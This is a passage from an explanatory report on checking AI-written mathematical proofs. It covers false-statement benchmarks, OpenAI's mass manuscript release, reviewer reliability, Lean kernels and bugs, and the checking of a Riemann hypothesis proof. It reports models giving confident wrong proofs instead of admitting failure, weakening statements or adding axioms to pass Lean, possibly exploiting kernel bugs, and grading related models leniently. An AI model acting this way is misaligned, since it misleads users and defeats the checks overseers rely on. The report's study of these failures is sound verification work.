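Later that year, *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presented a much larger collection of 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges graded the proofs and accepted 43% of them. Only 114 of more than 1,700 wrong solutions included a statement that the attempt had failed. At that rate, a claim of success is almost no evidence that a proof is correct. Even if every correct proof came with such a claim, the claim would raise the chance that a proof is correct from 43% to only about 45%.

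A correct final answer did not reliably indicate a correct proof. On problems with a known answer, o3's accuracy fell by almost 30% when the judges also required a correct proof, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by only 8%.

For First Proof, a February 2026 test of language models, a group of mathematicians posed ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not published. According to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, the best public models failed on nearly all of them and produced long, polished proofs instead of reporting failure. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten, and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. The company at first thought the model's answer to the second question was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians looked at it.

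Google DeepMind's research agent, Aletheia, offered solutions to six of the ten problems. On the other four, it either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. Most of the experts the company consulted judged each of the six solutions correct, though they disagreed about one. Under the scoring rule described earlier, which subtracts 3 points for a wrong answer, six right answers and four abstentions earn 6 points, while four wrong answers in place of the abstentions would lower the score to −6.

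MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, directly measures whether models detect false statements. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains that the researchers take a result from the abstract of a recent paper and alter it, for example by reversing an implication, so that it must be false if the original is true. They then ask a model to prove the altered statement. The model passes if it answers that the statement is false or that it can't prove it. The table compares the May 2026 results with the same models' scores on that year's USAMO.

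| Model | USAMO 2026 | False-statement test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

A model that is good at proving true statements may still fail to notice false ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote olympiad proofs almost equally well, but GPT-5.5 passed the false-statement test nearly twice as often.

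The test is harsher than much ordinary use, because a request to prove something implies that it is true, and the models could not search the web. A model could also score 100% by refusing every request. Still, the scores limit how much a reader can learn from a model's claim to have proved something. Suppose a statement is as likely to be true as false. GPT-5.5 offered proofs of 28% of the false statements, so even if it proved every true one, its claim to have a proof would raise the chance that the statement is true from 50% to at most 78%. The limit for Claude Opus 4.6 is 51%.

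These models, including GPT-5.5 from April 2026, are not the newest, and their successors may well be better at noticing false statements. The best models now write proofs far beyond olympiad level and settle research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But people also give them harder problems. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026), which tested models including GPT-5.6 Sol, found that models often produced elegant-looking but wrong proofs when they couldn't solve a problem.

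### 722 manuscripts at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of proofs by an internal model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) describes the 372 as groups of results, drawn from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. The claimed full solutions cover about 6% of the problems the model was given.

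*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the release's README file, which said that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". OpenAI's public announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentioned Lean files for "many of the proofs", so readers could infer that others had none, but it did not warn of errors. A model that summarised only the announcement could easily have stated a doubtful result as certain.

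OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics. People had found 17 faulty proofs in four days, but reviewers had barely started on the collection, so this count does not give an error rate.

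Other results in the collection also depend on one another. One 62-page manuscript is about whether an algorithm can determine if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. According to Leech and colleagues, its proof uses two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them when they wrote. If each of the three proofs independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that the final theorem's whole proof is right would be $0.9^3$, or about 73%. A reviewer who checks only the 62 pages can't justify a figure higher than the chance that the other two results are both right.

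Withdrawing a proof does not make its theorem false. One of the three withdrawn manuscripts was about whether certain objects in algebraic geometry, called Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, are algebraic. After the withdrawal, that question had the same status as before the release. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. The theorem was true, but nobody proved it until 1976.

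A model asked about a withdrawn result should say that the authors withdrew their proof and, if true, that it knows of no other proof. It should call the claim false only if somebody has disproved it. Copies of the original manuscripts remain online, so the model also needs to check the authors' list of revisions before citing a manuscript.

### How to check a proof

A person checking a model's proof, or a program that sends it to other models, can take these steps, starting with the cheapest.

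1. Compare the theorem at the end of the proof with the one the user asked about, word by word.
2. Look for a counterexample to the claim among small numbers, zero, negative numbers and extreme cases. Then do the same for each intermediate claim.
3. Look up every citation, and check both that the source contains the theorem and that the theorem's conditions hold here.
4. Open a new session with a model, give it the proof without the reasoning that led to it, and ask for the first step that doesn't follow.
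5. Send the proof to reviewers who are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as a model from another company or an expert in the field.
6. If anyone repairs the proof, start again, because a repair can introduce a new error.

The second step would have exposed the wrong proof about $2^p-1$ with one multiplication. If a claim covers infinitely many cases, a search that finds no counterexample proves little, because some false patterns hold for billions of cases. The search is still worth doing because many false claims fail early.

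Checking the proof in a new session helps because models are more confident in answers presented as their own. The reviewer's instructions also matter. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, the model that checks proofs for completeness must confirm that each step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. Unjustified assumptions usually pass as "standard facts", so the reviewer should state each such fact in full, including its conditions, and check that the proof meets them.

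Generating several proofs and choosing among them also helps. In the tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, a single attempt was right 26% of the time. Having a model pick the best of several attempts by the usual methods raised this to 36%, and having it rank the attempts against each other raised the rate to 47%. More than half of the chosen proofs were still wrong, so a chosen proof still needs to be checked.

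### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model has written a proof for an open problem, and the chance that it is right is 10%. That is close to the share of open conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved in the forecasting study described earlier. A reviewer then passes the proof. From past cases, this reviewer passes 95% of right proofs and 20% of wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.10\times0.95}{0.10\times0.95+0.90\times0.20}=\frac{0.095}{0.275}\approx0.35$$

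Out of 1,000 such proofs, the reviewer passes 95 of the 100 that are right and 180 of the 900 that are wrong. Most of the proofs that pass are therefore wrong, even though the reviewer catches four out of five wrong proofs. A rejection is much more informative, because a rejected proof has less than a 1% chance of being right.

For the same reason, a reviewer's overall accuracy can differ from the chance that a proof it passes is right. GPT-5 judged 90.8% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus correctly, and 43% of the proofs in that collection are right. If GPT-5 is equally accurate on right and wrong proofs, a proof it passes from the collection has an 88% chance of being right. With the same accuracy, a proof that had a 10% chance of being right before review would have only a 52% chance after passing.

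More reviewers help if their mistakes are independent. Asking the same model again usually helps much less, because it tends to miss the same things. Suppose a model always passes the 15% of wrong proofs that contain a fault it can't detect, and passes each of the others with a small probability, so that it passes 20% of wrong proofs overall. The table compares repeated passes from this model with passes from equally accurate reviewers whose mistakes are independent.

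| Passes in a row | Independent reviewers | Same model each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 71% | 40% |
| 3 | 92% | 39% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 36% |

With the same model reviewing, the chance that a passing proof is correct never gets above 40%, and it falls slightly after the second pass. The reviewer occasionally rejects a correct proof but never rejects one whose error it can't detect, so proofs with undetected errors make up a growing share of those that keep passing.

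The 15% is an assumption, but the olympiad study gives reasons to expect such shared blind spots. A model often used the same wrong approach in all four attempts at a problem, so a reviewer built on that model may well accept it too. Reviewers can also grade related models too generously. When o4-mini graded the olympiad proofs, it gave OpenAI's models 41.3% more points, relative to the human grades, than it gave the others. Two reviewers with different names and instructions but the same underlying model should therefore count as little more than one reviewer.

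Using a different model to check a proof helps only if that model is a good reviewer. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own USAMO 2026 solutions 85.7%, while the final grade after human review was 74.4%. It overgraded Claude Opus 4.6 by even more, giving it 66.1% instead of 47.0%, so the problem was leniency more than favouritism. GPT-5.4's grades were within one point of the final grades for all three models it graded, including itself. The human graders had seen the automated grades before settling on their own, which may have brought the two closer together. A designer should test a reviewer on proofs with known faults before relying on it to approve others.

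### What 99% certainty meant for the Kepler conjecture

Expert referees face the same problem. In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that equal balls cannot be packed more densely than in the pyramids grocers use to stack oranges, where they fill about 74% of the space. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with his student Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of this that took about 300 pages and relied on about three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to 12 referees. After about four years they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was right but could not certify all the computer calculations.

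Annals of Mathematics published Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2005. Hales wanted more certainty than the referees could give, so he organised a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. The project succeeded in 2014.

For many decisions, 99% certainty would be enough, and it is about the level at which a model could answer the ibuprofen question without a hedge. Mathematicians want more, partly because they build on each other's theorems, so small doubts add up. The 99% was also a judgement rather than a measured success rate, since no panel has refereed hundreds of comparable proofs and later learned which were right.

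Human reviewers can share blind spots too. In the Open Proof Corpus, pairs of judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded. If their mistakes are independent, each judge's error rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)^2+p^2=0.904$$

which gives about 5%. But when a subtle error fools both judges, they agree, and the calculation counts them both as right. The true error rate could therefore be higher. Most of the disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, which is the kind of mistake that two people can easily make together.

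A model asked in 2005 whether the Kepler conjecture was true could have said that Hales had published a proof, and that the referees were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computer calculations. Since 2014, a model has been able to say without qualification that the conjecture is true and that Hales proved it.

### What a model may say at each stage

The table gives suitable wording for a claim that depends on the model's own new proof. At every stage, the model can state without hedging which checks actually took place.

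| Stage | What the model may say |
|---|---|
| It has no complete proof | "I couldn't prove this. My argument breaks down at step 4." |
| It has written a proof that nobody has checked | "Here is a possible proof. I haven't checked it, and step 4 is the one most likely to be wrong." |
| It has tested cases and found no counterexample | "The claim holds for every case up to 10,000. My proof of the general claim still needs checking." |
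| The same model has passed the proof in a new session | "A second check by the same model found no error, but it could have missed the same mistake twice." |
| Different models with good records have passed it | "This proof is probably right. Two other models found no error, but no expert has checked it." |
| Experts have checked all of it and found no error | "This is proved." The model names the proof and who checked it. |
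| A reviewer has found a fault in the proof | "This proof fails at step 2. The claim may still be true." |
| Somebody has found a counterexample | "The claim is false: $2^{11}-1=23\times89$." |

"Probably right" in the fifth row assumes that the proof had a reasonable chance of being right before it was reviewed. For a famous problem on which almost every earlier attempt has failed, that chance may be well below 10%, and even after two good independent reviews the proof may still be more likely wrong than right. The model should then report the reviews without calling the proof "probably right".

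When a theorem is well established, the model's own proof hardly affects how certain the theorem is. If a student asks for a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the model should state the theorem without hedging, because mathematicians have known it for more than two thousand years. If the model is unsure of a step in its proof, it should say so about that step, so that the student doesn't doubt the theorem.

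## Checking a proof with a proof assistant

People and models can both miss a faulty step in an informal proof. A proof assistant checks every step by computer. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Here is a complete Lean theorem stating that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```
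theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : m % 2 = 0) (hn : n % 2 = 0) : (m + n) % 2 = 0 := by
  omega
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two natural numbers, $m$ and $n$. The second line gives two assumptions, that $m$ and $n$ each leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 2. The conclusion, that $m+n$ does too, comes after the colon. Together these make up the formal statement. The proof comes after `:=` and is a single command, `omega`. This command is a tactic, a small program that builds proofs, and it handles whole-number arithmetic.

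The tactic produces a full proof in which each step applies a rule of logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem. Lean passes that proof to the kernel, the small part of the program that accepts or rejects each step. Nobody has to trust the tactic, or the model that chose it, because a sound kernel rejects an invalid proof wherever it came from. If somebody changes the last 0 to a 1, which makes the theorem false, `omega` finds no proof and Lean reports an error.

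A writer who hasn't finished a proof can put `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the file with a warning, and it would do the same for the false version ending in 1. A file whose proof is `sorry` can therefore compile (run through Lean without errors) without proving the theorem.

Axioms are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal. Anyone can add an axiom to a file, even a false one, but the command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, along with any use of `sorry`. Rute (2025), in a discussion among Lean users, suggested that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He could still imagine adding one for an important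 earlier result that is too hard to formalise. A theorem proved this way is conditional on that earlier result.

### A model and a checker in a loop

Formal proofs used to take years to write. By Hales's estimate, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and runs to 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ($a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is above 2). Its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

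AI systems that write formal proofs typically work in a loop:

1. The model drafts an informal proof and splits it into small lemmas.
2. It writes the formal statement. Once a person has approved the statement, the system stores a copy that the model can't edit.
3. It writes the proof in outline, with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof.
4. Lean runs the file and returns a list of errors, each with a line number and often the facts still to prove.
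5. The model repairs the errors, fills in the lemmas and runs Lean again, until no errors and no `sorry` remain.
6. A separate program checks the axioms and compares the theorem with the stored statement.

Models also rely on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to Hales. A proof can use any of these theorems by name, as long as it also shows that the theorem's conditions hold.

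Lean would reject the earlier wrong proof that $2^p-1$ is prime whenever $p$ is prime. It would report an unknown name for the invented theorem of Lucas. If the model cited the true theorem instead, Lean would report an error because that theorem doesn't give the fact the proof needs. The model could then prove in Lean that $2^{11}-1$ is not prime, which would disprove the claim.

The loop also encourages the model to remove errors by any available means, such as adding the missing fact as an axiom or weakening the statement until it is easy to prove. The stored statement and the axiom check are meant to catch these changes.

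A pass from Lean is much stronger evidence than a pass from the reviewer in the previous section, which raised a proof's chance of being right from 10% to only 35%. Suppose a model works on 100,000 claims, of which 10% are true. It gets half of the true claims through Lean in the time allowed, and one in every 10,000 false claims also passes because of an undiscovered bug. Then 5,000 true claims and nine false ones pass, so a claim that passes has a 99.8% chance of being true.

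A failed proof attempt is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The other 5,000 true claims fail along with nearly all of the 90,000 false ones, so a claim that fails still has about a 5% chance of being true. The model may have run out of time, or Mathlib may have lacked a definition it needed.

A designer can make the model's wording depend on these results. The program that runs Lean records whether the file compiled, which axioms it used and whether the statement matched. The designer decides in advance which sentence the model may use for each recorded result, and a filter blocks "Lean has checked this proof" when the record doesn't support it. This is safer than asking the model how the check went, because models rarely report that a proof attempt has failed.

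### Kevin Buzzard's four questions

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about AI-generated Lean code. He published it on November 12, after OpenAI had released hundreds of papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Buzzard had no reason to expect that code to fail, but nobody had yet asked all four questions about many of the papers.

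Only a person who knows both Lean and the mathematics can reliably judge whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Lean accepts any well-formed statement, including a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows zeros and is false because $0^3+0^3=0^3$.

Anyone with a big enough computer can check whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he first put the code in a sandbox, which cuts a program off from the rest of the computer, because code from an AI could in theory delete his files. His own machine then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

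The result of a check can change with the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind that website's pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release. Eight theorems in the other files now depended on an axiom that their pages didn't list, although nobody had edited the files. A model that reports a successful check should therefore give the version of Lean.

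Reading the last line of a proof isn't enough to tell whether the code proves the intended statement, because a file can redefine a familiar term and then prove something trivial about it. A program called Comparator checks for this. According to Lean's package directory, the user supplies a "challenge" file, which states the theorem with `sorry` as its proof, along with the solution and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator then checks that the solution proves the same theorem, with the same underlying definitions and only the permitted axioms.

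To check whether a proof exploits a bug in the kernel, Comparator's `--paranoid` option reruns the proof through several kernels, some written independently by other programmers.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep applying the same rule, which is to halve the number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

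On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it. Nanoda is an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan showed that the trick behind the disproof could prove a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the trick could have "proved" the conjecture just as easily.

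The official kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Nanoda did check that part but had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan reported the bug in Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues posted a fix for Lean within an hour of that report.

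Two kernels protect well against accidents. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a given false proof, and their bugs were unrelated, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in a million. They protect less well against a person or program searching for a false proof that both accept. The Collatz proof was one that both accepted, because the official kernel never inspected one part of it and the old version of nanoda let that part through. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

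Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel contains too much, because it has built-in rules for complicated definitions. Other systems derive such definitions from a few simple principles, which is laborious but keeps that code outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He also sees no need to store complete proofs for other programs to recheck, which takes a great deal of memory. He knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted, and here nanoda failed too. He doesn't claim that systems like his are immune, since people have found such bugs in Isabelle as well. He recommends HOL Light and HOL4, which have smaller kernels, to anyone who cares most about soundness.

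De Moura says the bug was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's logic. He argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep every kernel up to date. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI later searched the official kernel with an AI trained for cybersecurity and found several more mistakes. Nanoda caught all of them, which supports de Moura's case for independent checking. This partly meets Paulson's challenge, although these were test cases from a deliberate search and not published false proofs. Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel still holds, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs.

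Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, tried something close to Paulson's approach. On July 30, the day Paulson's post appeared, he asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simple system based on set theory. After a few weeks, the checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). He then turned to a checker that could be proved correct once.

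The result was con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's supervision. Whatever con-leche accepts is true in a model built from ordinary sets, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Lean began to ship with it in October, as de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof covers con-leche's method but not the compiler that turns its code into a running program. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both versions accept a false proof.

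Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so there is some circularity. A bug in the official kernel could in principle have let a faulty consistency proof through. But a false theorem would pass both checkers only if con-leche also had a mistake of its own that let the same theorem through.

Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. Designers should still plan for it, since AI models are now good at finding such bugs and a model whose proofs are checked by Lean has a reason to look for them.

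### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The verified kernels had shipped with Lean for about five weeks when Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was roughly seven times the size of Mathlib, with 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files and, by Maier's account, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A written version drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it, so there was no paper. Nobody could check the proof by reading it, so its acceptance depended on the answers to Buzzard's four questions.

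The question about the formal statement was unusually easy, because Alpöge proved the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. It covers every complex number $s$ and can be written as

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The negative even numbers are the trivial zeros, which the hypothesis leaves out. The condition $s\neq1$ is needed because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, while Lean has to give it a value everywhere. The Lean and Mathlib communities say that experts in Lean and in number theory have vetted this definition, so reviewers had one short formula to read and a library they already trusted.

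Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all the files without errors on the day of the release and lists his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Alpöge had proved five headline theorems: the Riemann hypothesis and four on the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions. All five depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. The 8,322 Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a doctored library. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, a plain record of every step that other programs can recheck without running the original code.

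To check whether the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a challenge file that contained the five theorems and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a separate tool built into con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorems matched those in the file.

The kernel checks took the longest. By the evening of November 20, the official kernel had accepted every file, one at a time. Nanoda had accepted the whole exported proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche in just over three. Lean4lean, a kernel by Mario Carneiro, also accepted every file, but this is weaker independent confirmation because Lean4lean copies part of the official kernel's design and had the same bug in July. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers also ran kernels written in C# and Java.

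This variety matters because Claude helped to write both the proof and con-leche. If con-leche had been the only checker, the two might have shared a blind spot, as can happen when a model reviews its own proofs. Nanoda and the official kernel are older programs by human developers.

Some runs ended without a verdict, which is easy to mistake for a rejection. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but newer versions accepted it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and passed all five when Sutherland raised the limit. A model that summarised these logs as "two checkers rejected the proof" would have misled its readers.

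On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities announced "full confidence" that the proof was correct and answered yes to each of Buzzard's questions. Their certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis, so a model should cite the checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein, who tested all five theorems, for the generalized version.

Maier noted that a few checks were still running on the morning of November 22. The official kernel had not finished checking the full export in either its normal or its hardened "paranoid" form, and the last stages of Comparator were also unfinished. The joint statement had already listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. This discrepancy hardly affects the verdict, because the official kernel had accepted every file separately and several other kernels had accepted the whole export. But there was good reason to finish the runs, because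 some of Alpöge's code skips Lean's usual front-end checks and relies on the kernel alone, and Buzzard was waiting for Comparator.

A much shorter proof soon made those runs less important. Volunteers had tried to trim the original by deleting code the final theorems didn't use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On November 25 Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines with the same five statements. Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core computer can build it in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful server. The next day Rubinstein ran Comparator on the rewrite with the `--paranoid` option. After five hours all six kernels had accepted the proof, including both forms of the official kernel. His computers didn't allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland got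 the same result with one. Rubinstein doesn't report a final result for the unfinished runs on the original export.

Alpöge and Claude have therefore proved the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has yet written an explanation that people can follow. Alpöge wrote that he hadn't mastered large parts of the argument. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but it reduces the central inequality to 13 hypotheses and takes them from the Lean code without proving them in prose. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and links each one to the code. The task may be smaller than one would expect from 17 million lines, because according to Jay the final argument needs only 6.6% of the original proof. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked.

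A model asked "Is the Riemann hypothesis true?" can answer, "Yes. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and several independent programs have checked the proof." If the user asks why it is true, the model should be much more careful. It can outline the proof, but it should add that nobody has yet published a complete explanation and that its own summary may contain mistakes, since the Lean check does not cover a model's paraphrase.

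The Lean check also doesn't support anyone else's proof. On November 20 the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in the draft using AI models. A model can be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still tell a user that Masullo's current draft doesn't prove it.

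### What a model may say after each check

How much checking a claim needs depends on where the proof came from. If a student proves a routine lemma with standard tactics, one pass through an up-to-date official kernel is enough to state the lemma without hedging, because ordinary work is very unlikely to trigger a kernel bug by accident. An AI-generated proof of a famous conjecture needs all four of Buzzard's questions answered, because the model may have made thousands of attempts, and a search that long is more likely to find a loophole. The table is for proofs of this second kind.

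| Check reached | What the model may say |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts the statement, with `sorry` as the proof | "I've written the claim in Lean, but I haven't proved it." |
| The model ran out of time with errors left | "I couldn't get a proof through Lean. The claim may still be true." |
| One lemma still has `sorry` as its proof | "Lean accepts the rest of the proof, but I haven't proved Lemma 4." |
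| The file compiles but uses an added axiom | "Lean accepts this proof if we assume Lemma 4, which nobody has proved." |
| The file compiles with only the standard axioms | "Lean accepts a proof of this formal statement. Nobody has yet confirmed that the statement means what you asked." |
| An expert has read the statement, and Comparator has matched the proof to it | "Lean's official kernel accepts a proof of this theorem. Independent kernels haven't rechecked it yet." |
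| Up-to-date independent kernels have accepted it too | "This is proved." The model names the proof and who checked it. |
| A checker stopped without a verdict | "One checker couldn't process the proof. It didn't find an error." |
| Somebody has shown that the proof relies on a kernel bug | "That proof relied on a bug in Lean, so it doesn't settle the conjecture." |

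## Whether the formal proof matches the written claim

A kernel checks a formal proof of a formal statement, but readers usually care about a theorem in a paper. After a successful Lean check, a model might make any of three claims, each needing more support than the last.

1. "The formal statement is proved." The kernel's acceptance is enough.
2. "The theorem is proved." The formal statement, and every definition it uses, must also mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem.
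3. "The written proof is correct." Every step of the written argument must also be right, and Lean has checked those steps only if the formal proof follows them.

Faithfulness is the match between a text and its formal version. It is a particular concern in autoformalisation, where an AI translates ordinary mathematics into a formal language, because the AI writes both the formal statement and the proof.

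### Errors in the formal statement

The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem mentioned earlier comes from Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post and takes only two lines of Lean. It states that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$, if $n$ is at least 3, then $a^n+b^n$ is different from $c^n$. This is false, even though it looks right. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ with $n=3$ is a counterexample. Requiring $a$ and $b$ to be positive would fix it.

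This mistake would do little damage, because the statement is false and Lean would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the weak version. In the extreme case, nothing satisfies the theorem's conditions. "If some natural number is less than 0, then P ≠ NP" is true because no natural number is less than 0, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it.

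In real cases, the mismatch is usually less obvious. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026), Meek, Ge and colleagues had an AI agent formalise a textbook. One theorem in the book covers matrices of every size $n$, but the agent proved it only for $n=1$ to 7, as seven theorems. Elsewhere it added conditions that aren't in the book and formalised only one of the three quantities in a definition. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a file that compiles even though it defines "congruent number" as `True`.

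Lean's conventions cause other errors. Every operation in Lean has to return something, so $2/0$ is 0, and $2-3$ is 0 in the natural numbers. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) give an algebra example in *Beyond Compilation*. A textbook states that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. An AI translated this almost word for word. But Mathlib defines the "inverse" of a matrix that has none as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity, and the Lean statement is false.

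Sometimes the Lean code states a different theorem from the one the paper claims to prove. Buzzard counts around 38 papers, out of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code (13%), where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a model given a paper with Lean code could easily report that Lean has checked Lech's conjecture.

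Even an expert may struggle to read a formal statement if Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line, but a recent Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the groups from which all finite groups are built. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups.

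He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. It is evidence against some errors. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and have no proof. But a definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

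### Assumptions inside a checked theorem

A theorem can pass Lean's check while assuming facts that have not been proved in Lean, as happened in the study of 100 open conjectures by Khaitan and colleagues. All nine conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra resolved have Lean certificates, with no `sorry` and only the three standard axioms. But Mathlib lacks much of the geometry that the conjectures are about, so the researchers added some geometric facts to the theorems as assumptions. Two certificates, for example, assume a compactness theorem that guarantees a limit for certain sequences of functions.

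The paper's abstract mentions such assumptions for "a couple of questions". Its appendix lists them for eight of the nine certificates, and the ninth builds standard geometric formulas into its definitions.

The command `#print axioms` doesn't list these assumptions, because they are conditions of the theorem, not axioms. Lean has checked that the conclusion follows from them. Some of the assumed facts are well-known theorems, so the larger risk may be that somebody transcribed one wrongly. A model should still name the assumptions, as in "Lean has checked this proof, assuming a compactness theorem that Mathlib doesn't yet contain."

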